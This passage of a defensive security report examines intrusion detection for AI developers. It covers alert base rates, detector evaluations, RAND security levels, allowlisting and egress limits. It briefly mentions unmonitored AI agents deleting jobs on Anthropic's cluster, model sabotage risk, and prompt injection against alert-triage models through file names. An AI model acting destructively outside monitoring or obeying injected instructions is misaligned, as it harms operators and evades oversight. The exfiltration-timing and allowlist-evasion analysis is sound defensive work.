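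Immediate forwarding protects the records a host sends before an intruder gains root on it, but the intruder can falsify any it sends afterwards. Flow records and cloud logs come from other systems, so root on the host isn't enough to alter them. If the intruder in Ben's account had gained root on the host at 14:25, the analyst could still have relied on the login and spawner records, which had arrived by then. The analyst could also have relied on the flow record, which showed 40 gigabytes, and the company's cloud log, which showed no matching upload.

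## How often would an alert be right?

If the records are joined, an analyst can settle a case like Ben's with a few searches and a phone call. But first someone has to pick out the alert about Ben's account from that day's alerts, most of which will be false. The share of false alerts depends more on how rare attacks are than on how good the detector is.

### From false positive rate to precision

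A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags, while its precision is the share of its alerts that concern a real attack. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1% for a product whose alerts are wrong 99 times out of 100.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this in 2000 with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a share b of all events is malicious. This is the base rate. The detector catches a share d of the malicious events and flags a share f of the harmless ones. Out of N events, it raises N × b × d true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts removes N:

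precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Take a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones,

so its precision is 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or about 1%. For 50% precision, the false alerts would also have to number 9.9, which requires a false positive rate of 9.9 ÷ 999,990, or about 1 in 100,000.

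| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Catching more attacks makes much less difference to precision. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten of that day's million records, which is twice the base rate above. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every malicious record would reach 66% precision, and one that caught 70% would reach 58%.

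Ten malicious events a day is a high estimate for a research group. If the group had ten in a year, the detector in the fourth row would raise about 3,650 false alerts and 9.9 true ones, a precision of 0.3%. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify more than 99.999% of events correctly.

### What analysts at a research centre face

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured these proportions at NCSA, where a security team of nine protects a network with more than 17,000 active users. They analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. They also sorted the alerts from the last 20 months of that period by cause.

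| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a harmless explanation. For example, a rule might flag an outdated encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired. The rule works as intended, but the analyst still loses time on the alert.

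Even the figure of 1,114 makes the alerts look more useful than they were. Three attacks produced these alerts, and 1,101 of them came from a single compromised database server that was scanning other machines. In another case, someone mining cryptocurrency from an internal account raised one alert, on a day with almost 25,000. Network alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the four years, and the team learned of those from account owners or other sources.

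Assuming each takes ten minutes to check, the 1,000 false alerts a day in the worked example would take 167 hours, the full working day of 21 analysts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the false alarm rate affects people's judgement. At a US university, 51 participants, many of them probably students, sorted 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were.

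| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were right | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant. Most of the fall in precision is probably another effect of the base rate. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, but the second group had 43 false alarms to misjudge and only seven real attacks to find. The 40% increase in time is better evidence that false alarms made the work harder. Neither group faced a false alarm rate close to 99%, or had to judge alarms for a full working week.

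Better rules reduce the alert load before any statistical analysis. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined network detection rules and found that those that don't limit repeated alerts, or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, gave analysts significantly more unnecessary work. Rules that match a general characteristic, which their designers expect to catch more attacks, also added work. NCSA reduces its load by automatically blocking many of the addresses that scan its network.

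### Scoring sequences of events

A single download or compilation on a research machine is weak evidence of an attack, but a particular series of such events may be stronger evidence. Cao (2019), in *On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, tested this idea at NCSA with a detector called PULSAR. For each user, PULSAR keeps a model called a factor graph, which uses the events so far to estimate which of 11 stages an attack has reached, from harmless use to data theft. It weights each event or series of events based on how often it occurred in past attacks.

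In one staged attack, the attacker caused 15 of the day's 97,327 events. The first few were scans, which are too common to justify a response. The attacker then listed the logged-in users and checked the kernel version, which raised suspicion slightly. When they put source code in a folder held in memory and compiled it, the sequence matched earlier attacks, and PULSAR recommended stopping the user just before the attempt to gain root access.

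In the first of three tests, Cao's team trained PULSAR on 60 of NCSA's past attacks, and it identified 55 of the other 60. In the second, the team replayed ten attacks new to NCSA among live traffic and compared PULSAR with the methods NCSA already used.

| Method | Stopped before the system was compromised | Stopped before data loss | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSAR | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.020% |
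| Hand-written correlation rules | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.051% |
| Statistical anomaly scores | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.040% |

The third test covered a month of normal operation, with about 94,000 events a day. PULSAR's false positive rate was 0.009%, or about nine false detections a day. NCSA had recorded 120 successful attacks in ten years, roughly one a month, so even a detector that caught every attack would raise about 270 false alerts for each one at that rate, a precision of 0.4%. Nine alerts a day are still few enough to read, and three of the nine deserved attention because they involved known malicious files that users had downloaded by mistake. A security team should consider the daily number of alerts as well as the precision.

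Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2024), in *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure*, extended the analysis to more than 200 incidents since 2002. They found that sequences of two to four alerts are useful for stopping attacks, because an attack with only one alert happens too suddenly to stop and by the fifth alert the damage has usually begun. In about 60% of the incidents, someone downloaded source code over an unencrypted connection, compiled it as a kernel module and erased the traces.

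They also report that the detector spotted ransomware on a decoy database and warned the security team twelve days before a similar attack on NCSA. Judging by the date, time and method, the later attack was the one on the database server that Yang and colleagues describe, in which the attacker got in. The warning was correct, but nobody closed the misconfigured database in time. The paper gives no false positive rate for the deployment. Alerts on a decoy are also easy to get right, because nearly everyone who logs in to one is an attacker.

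PULSAR was least reliable at recognising the stage in which an attacker obtains and compiles tools. Cao attributes this to overlap with legitimate work. At NCSA, 89% of the users who downloaded files were legitimate. The overlap is probably larger at an AI developer. Process records also miss most of what notebooks do, so part of an attack sequence can be missing from them.

### Graphs of processes, files and connections

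Provenance graphs are meant to recover these relations from host records. Each process, file and network connection is a node, and each action, such as a process reading a file, is a link between two nodes. A detector learns what normal links look like during a quiet period, then flags nodes that don't fit. In Ben's session, the graph would link the notebook kernel to the credentials file, and to the weights and the outside address if the sensor had recorded those connections. Because the links persist, the graph can connect events whether they are minutes or days apart.

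Many papers report near-perfect results for such detectors, but recent re-evaluations are much less favourable. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) put eight of them into a common framework because earlier studies had used incompatible labels, data splits and measures. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) then audited the code of nine. One detector, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 94% on a standard dataset, but only 7 of its 994 alarms (0.7%) were for nodes labelled as part of the attack. The higher figure came from a scoring rule that gives credit for attack nodes within two links of an alarm and ignores false alarms equally close to an attack.

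Moon and colleagues also found that four of the implementations used the attack labels in the test data to choose a model version or threshold, which a defender can't do before an attack happens. When they retrained four configurations without using the labels this way, average scores for ranking attacks fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale. In their main comparison on three machines, no configuration averaged more than 10 attack nodes among its 100 highest-ranked nodes. The ranking is sensitive to details, though, and one detector reached the maximum score on one machine once it represented file paths differently.

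*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a plain list of the program names and file paths seen in training. Anything not on the list raised an alert. Across four datasets, the list matched or beat the selected published detectors on the main measures of alert quality. A more elaborate model clearly did better only on the dataset with the most complete and varied records. Much of these detectors' apparent skill may therefore come from noticing new names, which appear on a research machine whenever someone installs a package.

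In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on data from customers of two security services. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious node above a random harmless one; guessing gives 50%. The average AUC was 61% for a real mining attack on cloud servers and 57% for a long-running theft of information.

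The best detector, NodLink, scored above 90% on both attacks, but in the mining case it also raised nearly 40,000 false alarms. Many were repeats, because every new run of a program creates a new node. With each program or file counted only once, NodLink flagged 112 malicious items and 321 harmless ones, which a team could review in a few days. Orthrus, the most conservative detector, averaged nine true and nine false alarms in the mining case, enough to start an investigation, but it missed the information theft completely.

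### Anomaly scores for users and groups

An intruder with a stolen password may use only ordinary programs, so a known sequence or an odd link may not appear. A change in the account's behaviour may still stand out. Axelsson doubted whether defenders could detect such impostors without anomaly detection, but the anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for his example. In Cao's replay test, the statistical scores, based on measures such as days since a user's last login, detected only 11.4% of the attack activity.

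Scoring each user once a day, rather than scoring every event, keeps the number of alerts small. Suppose a group has 100 researchers and 250 working days a year, which makes 25,000 scores. With a false positive rate of 1%, the group gets 250 false alerts a year, or one per working day. If an intruder is active in one account for 11 of those days and the detector flags half of them, there are also 5.5 true alerts. About 2% of alerts are therefore correct (5.5 ÷ 255.5), but one alert a day is easy to check with a phone call.

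Scoring teams of ten people would cut the false alerts to 25 a year at the same rate. But it would mix the intruder's activity with that of ten researchers, and a 140-gigabyte theft could go unnoticed in a week when the team uploads several terabytes. Team scores suit attacks that affect many accounts at once, such as a malicious package that everyone installs. For a single stolen account, it is probably better to score the user and treat the team's behaviour as context, as in the peer-group adjustment described earlier.

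### Do the test data resemble research machines?

Most tests of graph detectors use datasets from exercises run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, which published them in 2018 and 2020. Xiao and colleagues compared one of these datasets with data from a real user's machine. For more than 96% of processes in the DARPA data, more than four-fifths of the records had already appeared in the training period. The same was true of about 65% of processes on the real machine, where roughly 20% of processes were entirely new.

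They then ran the five detectors for a week on a Windows machine whose activity changed every day. Three had false positive rates above 23%, with no attack in progress. In the worked example, a rate of 23% would mean 230,000 false alerts a day. Research machines, where people run new code daily, are probably more like this machine than like DARPA's. Grouping similar processes and dismissing the frequent ones reduced NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, and the analysts' work by two-thirds.

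Thresholds also fail when activity changes. A common method is to record the highest score during a harmless period and raise an alert for anything above it. If that period has N scores and new harmless activity follows the same pattern, each new item has a 1 ÷ (N + 1) chance of exceeding them all. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would need about 100,000 harmless examples. When Moon and colleagues gave one detector only a small part of its calibration data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. On a research machine, even a large N doesn't guarantee a low rate, because next month's harmless activity won't follow this month's pattern.

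If a detector's false positive rate is ten times higher on research machines than in its published test, an expected precision of 50% falls to 9%. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the average AUC fell by 27% when detectors moved to a different machine and by 38% when they moved between Windows and Linux, so a group should train a detector on its own machines. It should then run the detector silently for several weeks and count the alerts before analysts have to answer them. An intruder may already be present during training, as in the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied.

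NCSA's records come from a real research network, so they are closer to the conditions at an AI developer, but they mainly cover logins, network traffic and system logs. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* calls for an open dataset of Jupyter logs from scientific work and notes that someone must first work out how to anonymise them. Until such data exist, readers can learn little about notebooks from published error rates.

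### Language models that sort alerts

A language model can read an alert together with its context and suggest whether an analyst should look at it. In Xiao and colleagues' example from the mining attack, the model decoded a disguised command, explained each step, recognised a known mining script and extracted the attacker's server address. An analyst might need several minutes to do the same work. But this one success doesn't show how often the model would dismiss real attacks or call harmless installation scripts malicious.

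If such a model dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones, the 1,000 false alerts in the worked example would fall to 50 and the 9.9 true ones to 9.4. By the base-rate formula, precision would rise from 1% to 16%. To reach 50%, the model would have to dismiss about 99% of the false alerts. Even the 95% model would save the analysts most of their time, so it may be worth using if the team regularly checks a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

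An attacker can put instructions for the model in a file name or a command, which the model may then read. The model should therefore rank alerts but have no permission to close them or change the rules. Alerts on the most sensitive files should reach a person regardless of how the model ranks them.

Simpler methods can also sort alerts well. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. Most research groups will never have anywhere near that many attacks to learn from. The model works on existing alerts, so it can't find attacks that raised none.

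### Do base rates doom detection?

The arithmetic so far might suggest that no detector can work when attacks are this rare. That would be true if analysts had to judge each event alone, on one signal. Combining signals changes the result considerably. Suppose a second signal fires for 90% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones, independently of the first, and the system raises an alert only when both fire. The worked example becomes

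9.9 × 0.90 = 8.9 true alerts and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false ones,

which gives a precision of 47% instead of 1%. The price is one missed malicious event a day. A third signal of the same quality would leave 8.0 true alerts and 0.1 false ones, or 99%.

These figures assume that the two signals are independent, so that a false alert from one does not make a false alert from the other more likely. On research machines, false alerts often occur together. A researcher who uploads a finished project at midnight triggers the alerts for volume, time of day and perhaps a new destination, all for the same harmless reason. The next table shows how the precision of the two combined signals changes as they overlap more.

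| Share of the first signal's false alerts on which the second also fires | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

In an extreme case from NCSA's data, penetration tests that the security team had arranged with outside companies raised 2.7 million alerts of various types. A system that counted each type as separate evidence would have rated an attack almost certain.

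Scoring whole sessions also raises precision, because an intruder usually leaves more than one trace. Suppose the million events belong to 500 sessions of 2,000 events each, and all ten malicious events fall in one session. The base rate is then 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100,000. Flagging every session that contains an alert would not help, because with two false alerts per session on average, about 86% of harmless sessions would have at least one. Flagging only sessions with eight or more alerts works much better. If false alerts are independent, a harmless session has about a 0.11% chance of reaching eight, so

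499 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.55

harmless sessions are flagged each day. The malicious session almost always passes the threshold, and precision is 1 ÷ 1.55, or about 65%, with the same detector that had 1% before.

In practice, false alerts come in bursts. If installing one unfamiliar package sets off 20 alerts, the same 1,000 false alerts might fall in 50 sessions, all of which would be flagged. Precision would then be 1 ÷ 51, about 2%. Counting repeated alerts with the same cause only once would remove most of these bursts. But a threshold of eight would still miss a careful intruder who leaves only three traces, so rare and serious signals need more weight than common ones.

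*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which a team waits for more evidence instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Because waiting delays the response, such a policy works better against a miner who stays for weeks than against the intruder in Ben's account, who needed less than 11 minutes. To respond quickly when the most sensitive files are at risk, a team may have to accept more false alerts or use decoy credentials, whose false positive rate is close to zero even without waiting.

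A team that combines signals should choose ones with different harmless causes. Upload volume and time of day are a poor pair, since a deadline affects both. An unknown login device and an upload to an outside storage account are better, because a new laptop doesn't normally change where a researcher sends data. The team can check this in its records by counting how often both signals fire in the same harmless session. If each fires in 1% of harmless sessions and the two are independent, both should fire in about 1 in 10,000. A much higher rate means the second signal adds less than it seems to.

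## How can an AI developer tell whether its coverage is good enough?

A security team can count false alerts because it sees every alert its detectors raise, but it has no way to count the intrusions its sensors miss. To judge its coverage, it has to decide which attackers it wants to detect, compare its controls with a benchmark for those attackers, and test the controls on the machines researchers actually use.

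### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for weights. Each level should stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to training methods in 2026. Each level includes all the measures from lower levels, and the levels for methods also assume the matching measures for weights. The table lists the measures most relevant to monitoring.

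| Level | Attackers it should stop | For weights (2024) | Added for methods (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Commercial endpoint security, such as antivirus; a log of access to the weights | EDR on key endpoints; intrusion detection on networks and hosts |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Detection that combines several sources; a view of every device on the network | Central management of laptops and phones; blocking of known malicious domains |
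| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software inventory; anomaly detection; an elite outside red team | Behaviour baselines for users; labels that restrict where files can go |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most operations | Strict program allowlisting; hardware limits on output; attempts to steal the developer's own weights | Tracking of copied data by the operating system; separate tests of each research compartment |
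| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Extreme isolation of the weights | Work on methods only at secure sites |

EDR on "key endpoints" is at level 1, the lowest level, for methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include every laptop, desktop and server that stores methods or administers a system that stores them. Most researchers' machines hold research code, so nearly all of them would count. The developer in the earlier coverage example, with a working agent on only 45% of its research machines, would fall short of level 1 even if it had bought some level 4 controls. RAND doesn't intend either set of benchmarks as a compliance checklist, but a gap that large at the lowest level is hard to excuse.

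Neither set includes a measure specifically for customised Linux machines or notebook servers. The 2024 benchmarks treat research as one of five environments, but that environment mainly covers work on large trained models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to set requirements by environment. They mention researchers' workstations and local copies of notebooks only when describing how attackers might get in. A footnote suggests enforcing file labels with SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel. A custom kernel may lack it, and a researcher with root may be able to switch it off.

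Some requirements also conflict on research machines. At level 3, RAND calls for personal devices to install critical updates within two days, but CrowdStrike advises customers to delay installing a new Linux kernel until the CrowdStrike sensor supports it. If support takes a week, the team must either miss RAND's deadline or lose telemetry for five days. It should record which it chose, because a report on patching alone wouldn't show the lost telemetry.

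### What developers say about their controls

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties security measures to the capabilities of its models. In October 2024, Anthropic added non-binding plans for stronger security, including an automatically compiled software inventory, research tools that give no direct access to model weights, and allowlisting on "every endpoint", so that each machine runs only approved programs.

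Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had introduced more than 100 new controls, mainly to protect model weights, by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anyone who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The next table covers the controls closest to endpoint monitoring.

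| Control | What Anthropic stated | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Program allowlisting | In place; with EDR, it blocks less sophisticated malware | Whether it covers Linux research machines, and with how many exceptions |
| EDR and device health checks | In place | The share of machines with a working sensor |
| Central logging | In place, with automated analysis and alerts | Whether it includes activity inside notebooks |
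| Egress limits | "Preliminary", around the systems that hold weights | The permitted rate |
| Honeypots | In place | Whether they have caught testers or intruders |

Outsiders can check some things indirectly. Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This is better evidence than a company's own description, but it doesn't show how much of a GPU cluster the sensors cover. Anthropic also says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early design, but it doesn't specify them.

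The company says its 2025 standard does not cover nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so the standard should not be judged against those threats. The company also said it planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and on research machines the number of exceptions may matter more than the list of controls.

The policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, has required regular risk reports since February. Since April, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of them. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February. It lists internal monitoring and security controls among the measures against sabotage by the company's own models, and rates the risk of such sabotage "very low but not negligible". Its appendices cover security monitoring and the protection of weights, and Anthropic redacted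 another appendix completely. An outside reviewer with access to the redacted text could check more than the public can, which is useful because monitoring can have gaps that a general description doesn't show, as with the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

Other developers publish similar policies. In 2024, RAND found that frameworks of this kind, including OpenAI's, had not yet set out concrete security measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls, including log monitoring and independent audits. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's. Neither framework specifies sensor coverage for research machines.

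### Allowlisting and the Python interpreter

Allowlisting can compensate for weak detection because a program that never starts can't do any damage. When someone starts a program, the allowlisting software typically compares the file with a list of approved ones and blocks it if there is no match. This works well against a cryptocurrency miner that an intruder has downloaded, but less well against Python code, because the program that starts is the Python interpreter, which has to be on the list because every researcher needs it.

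| Event | File that the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder starts a downloaded miner | The miner | Blocked |
| A researcher starts a training script | The Python interpreter | Allowed |
| An intruder starts a script that copies weights | The Python interpreter | Allowed |
| Either of them runs a notebook cell | None, because Python is already running | Allowed |
| PyTorch compiles a new helper for the GPU | The new helper, if the software checks libraries | Blocked unless exempt |

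Some products can also check script files when Python opens them, but a notebook cell reaches the kernel as a message, so there may be no file to check. In the attacks on Aqua Security's decoy servers, allowlisting would probably have stopped many of the miners, but not the ransomware that one attacker pasted into a notebook as Python code.

The last row is a problem for researchers because they compile new programs all day. If the team exempts the folders where they do this, an intruder can run programs there too. RAND, which asks for strict allowlisting at level 4, expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a proper security review because they depend on so much other software. Securing them or building replacements would take a great deal of work.

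A developer can still use strict allowlisting on machines that run few programs, such as the hub, the log store and the servers that hold weights. On a server with 30 approved programs, a blocked attempt to start any other program is also a good alert. For notebooks, restricting what Python can reach is more useful, for instance by running it in the kind of container suggested earlier for untrusted model files.

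### How much time egress limits buy

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a network or machine, whichever program sends it, so it also works against Python code. At level 3, RAND accepts such a limit as one way to let researchers run any code they like on the weights.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits per second the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

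A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with each weight stored in 4 bits, which would shrink a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. Part of a model may also be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

| Limit | 1 TB | 250 GB (4-bit copy) | 100 GB (a tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|
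| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |

Even the slowest of these rates only delays the theft. Intruders in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second could take about 119 gigabytes, which is 12% of the full terabyte but more than the whole 100-gigabyte version.

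The limit must also apply to the total across all machines. If 100 machines can each send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send 100 megabits per second, and the terabyte again leaves in 22 hours. In RAND's example, each approved researcher has a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, and at most 50 accounts have one. An intruder who used all 50 quotas could take only 50 gigabytes a month, so the full terabyte would take 20 months and the 100-gigabyte version two. At level 4, RAND suggests a hardware limit that lets all connections together send perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year.

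Few research machines could work under such limits. The researcher who sent 3 terabytes of saved models to company storage on a Friday evening would have needed 278 days at 1 megabit per second. The storage should be inside the protected network so that large copies never cross the limited connection. Where that isn't possible, the team can at least limit traffic to destinations outside the company.

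Anthropic describes its egress limits as experimental. It expects eventually to make them low enough that stealing model weights before anyone notices would be very difficult. To set them up, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection. A team that isn't ready to enforce a limit could get some of that benefit by listing every large outbound data flow and finding an owner for each.

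### Why neither control protects a short method

A bandwidth limit that still lets people send email can't stop them from sending out a description of a training method, which might fit on one page, or about 4 kilobytes. Sending that page takes about 0.03 seconds at 1 megabit per second. It would take only 36 seconds under the very strict limit of 400 kilobytes per hour that RAND suggests for some systems that hold weights.

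Allowlisting doesn't help either, because browsers, text editors and chat programs are all approved and any of them can send a page of text. The thief may not even need a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking. Participants in their workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call.

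Limiting who has the full method is more useful. In one of their scenarios, a researcher who selects training data needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With only basic security, she can open the whole recipe, and so can anyone who steals her password. At level 2, the recipe's owners send her a summary of the part she needs. Someone who steals her password then gets the summary but not the full recipe.

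This also makes monitoring easier. If the full recipe is on five machines instead of 200, the team can check the sensors on those five every day and review each time someone opens the file. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a document, so that the developer can trace a leaked copy to its source. The developer learns of the theft only after the copy turns up, and a thief who rewords the method may remove the differences.

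### Measuring what the sensors catch

A developer can measure its coverage with a regular series of tests, starting with the list of machines. Suppose the inventory has 400 machines. A network scan finds 330, of which 300 are in the inventory and 30 are not. The scan therefore found 75% of the listed machines. If it also found 75% of the unlisted ones, their total number is

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40.

The real number is probably higher, because a forgotten server is more likely to be switched off or connected to a part of the network that the scan can't reach. Repeating the scan at different times improves the estimate.

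The next test shows whether the sensors work. Each night, a scheduled job on every machine can start a small program that opens a decoy file and connects to an internal test address. The central log store should receive a process event, a file event and a network event. If any is missing, the sensor may be in one of the fallback or reduced modes described earlier. On JupyterHub, the job should open the file from a notebook that is already running, since most research code runs that way.

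The team can then replay harmless versions of real attacks. A tester might add an SSH key to a test account, read a decoy key from a notebook, or upload a file of random numbers to an outside storage account that the company owns. For each test, the team records whether:

- the event reached the log store;
- the record identified the tester;
- an alert followed;
- an analyst acted on it in time.

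Each failure needs a different repair. A missing event calls for a sensor or a new audit rule, and a missing name may call for a change to the hub's spawner. If nobody read the alert, more sensors will only add to the number of unread alerts.

Suppose the team runs three tests 20 times on each of three types of machine, and counts how often an analyst acted in time. These results are invented:

| Test | Workstations | GPU machines | JupyterHub |
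|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a downloaded program | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Reading a decoy key | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Uploading to an outside account | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Someone who steals data from a notebook would escape detection 90% of the time, even though the overall detection rate of 76% (137 of 180) might look acceptable to management. The team should therefore report results separately for every combination of technique and machine type. It should also report the false alerts that the same rules raised, because a rule that flagged every upload would score 20 out of 20 but be useless.

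A perfect score on only 20 tests still leaves some doubt. If the real detection rate were 86%, the team would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 20 successes in a row. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, the team would need 59 successes in a row. Automation makes that many tests practical for the most important techniques.

Testing only machines with working sensors overstates the detection rate. If the rate on those machines is 80%, but only 45% of research machines have working sensors and the rest detect nothing, the real rate across all research machines is 0.45 × 0.80 = 36%. Picking test machines at random from the corrected inventory avoids this mistake.

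Scripted tests cover only attacks their writers have thought of. A red team can look for others and show how the controls fail in combination. At level 3, RAND recommends a well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code and with employee credentials. On a research network, the red team could start with an ordinary researcher's JupyterHub account and try to take a dummy weight file and a made-up training method. Most analysts shouldn't know when the exercise happens, but someone must be able to stop it.

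At level 4, RAND adds software that constantly tries to contact an outside server from inside the protected environment, and people who manually look for ways to get data out. RAND includes honeypots at level 3, but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. A developer could help settle this disagreement by planting decoys without telling its red team and seeing whether the team touches them.

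Red-team exercises are too expensive to repeat often enough to measure detection rates reliably, so their main result is a list of failures to fix. The developer should turn each failure into a scripted test and rerun the relevant tests whenever it changes a kernel, GPU driver, sensor or notebook image, because any of these changes can undo a fix.

How good coverage needs to be depends on what the team is protecting. For weights behind a 1-megabit limit, the cautious estimate allows nine days to notice and stop a theft. If the team's median response in tests is two days but one test in ten takes 12 days, a tenth of thefts could succeed, so the target should apply to the slowest responses rather than the median. For a short method, an alert will almost always come too late to prevent the theft. A better target is to limit how many people and machines have the full description and to account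 for every time someone opens it.

Publishing the full table of results would show intruders which techniques go unnoticed. A developer could instead give the table to outside reviewers and publish only a few summary details, such as the share of research machines with a working sensor, the number of exemptions and the date of the last outside test.
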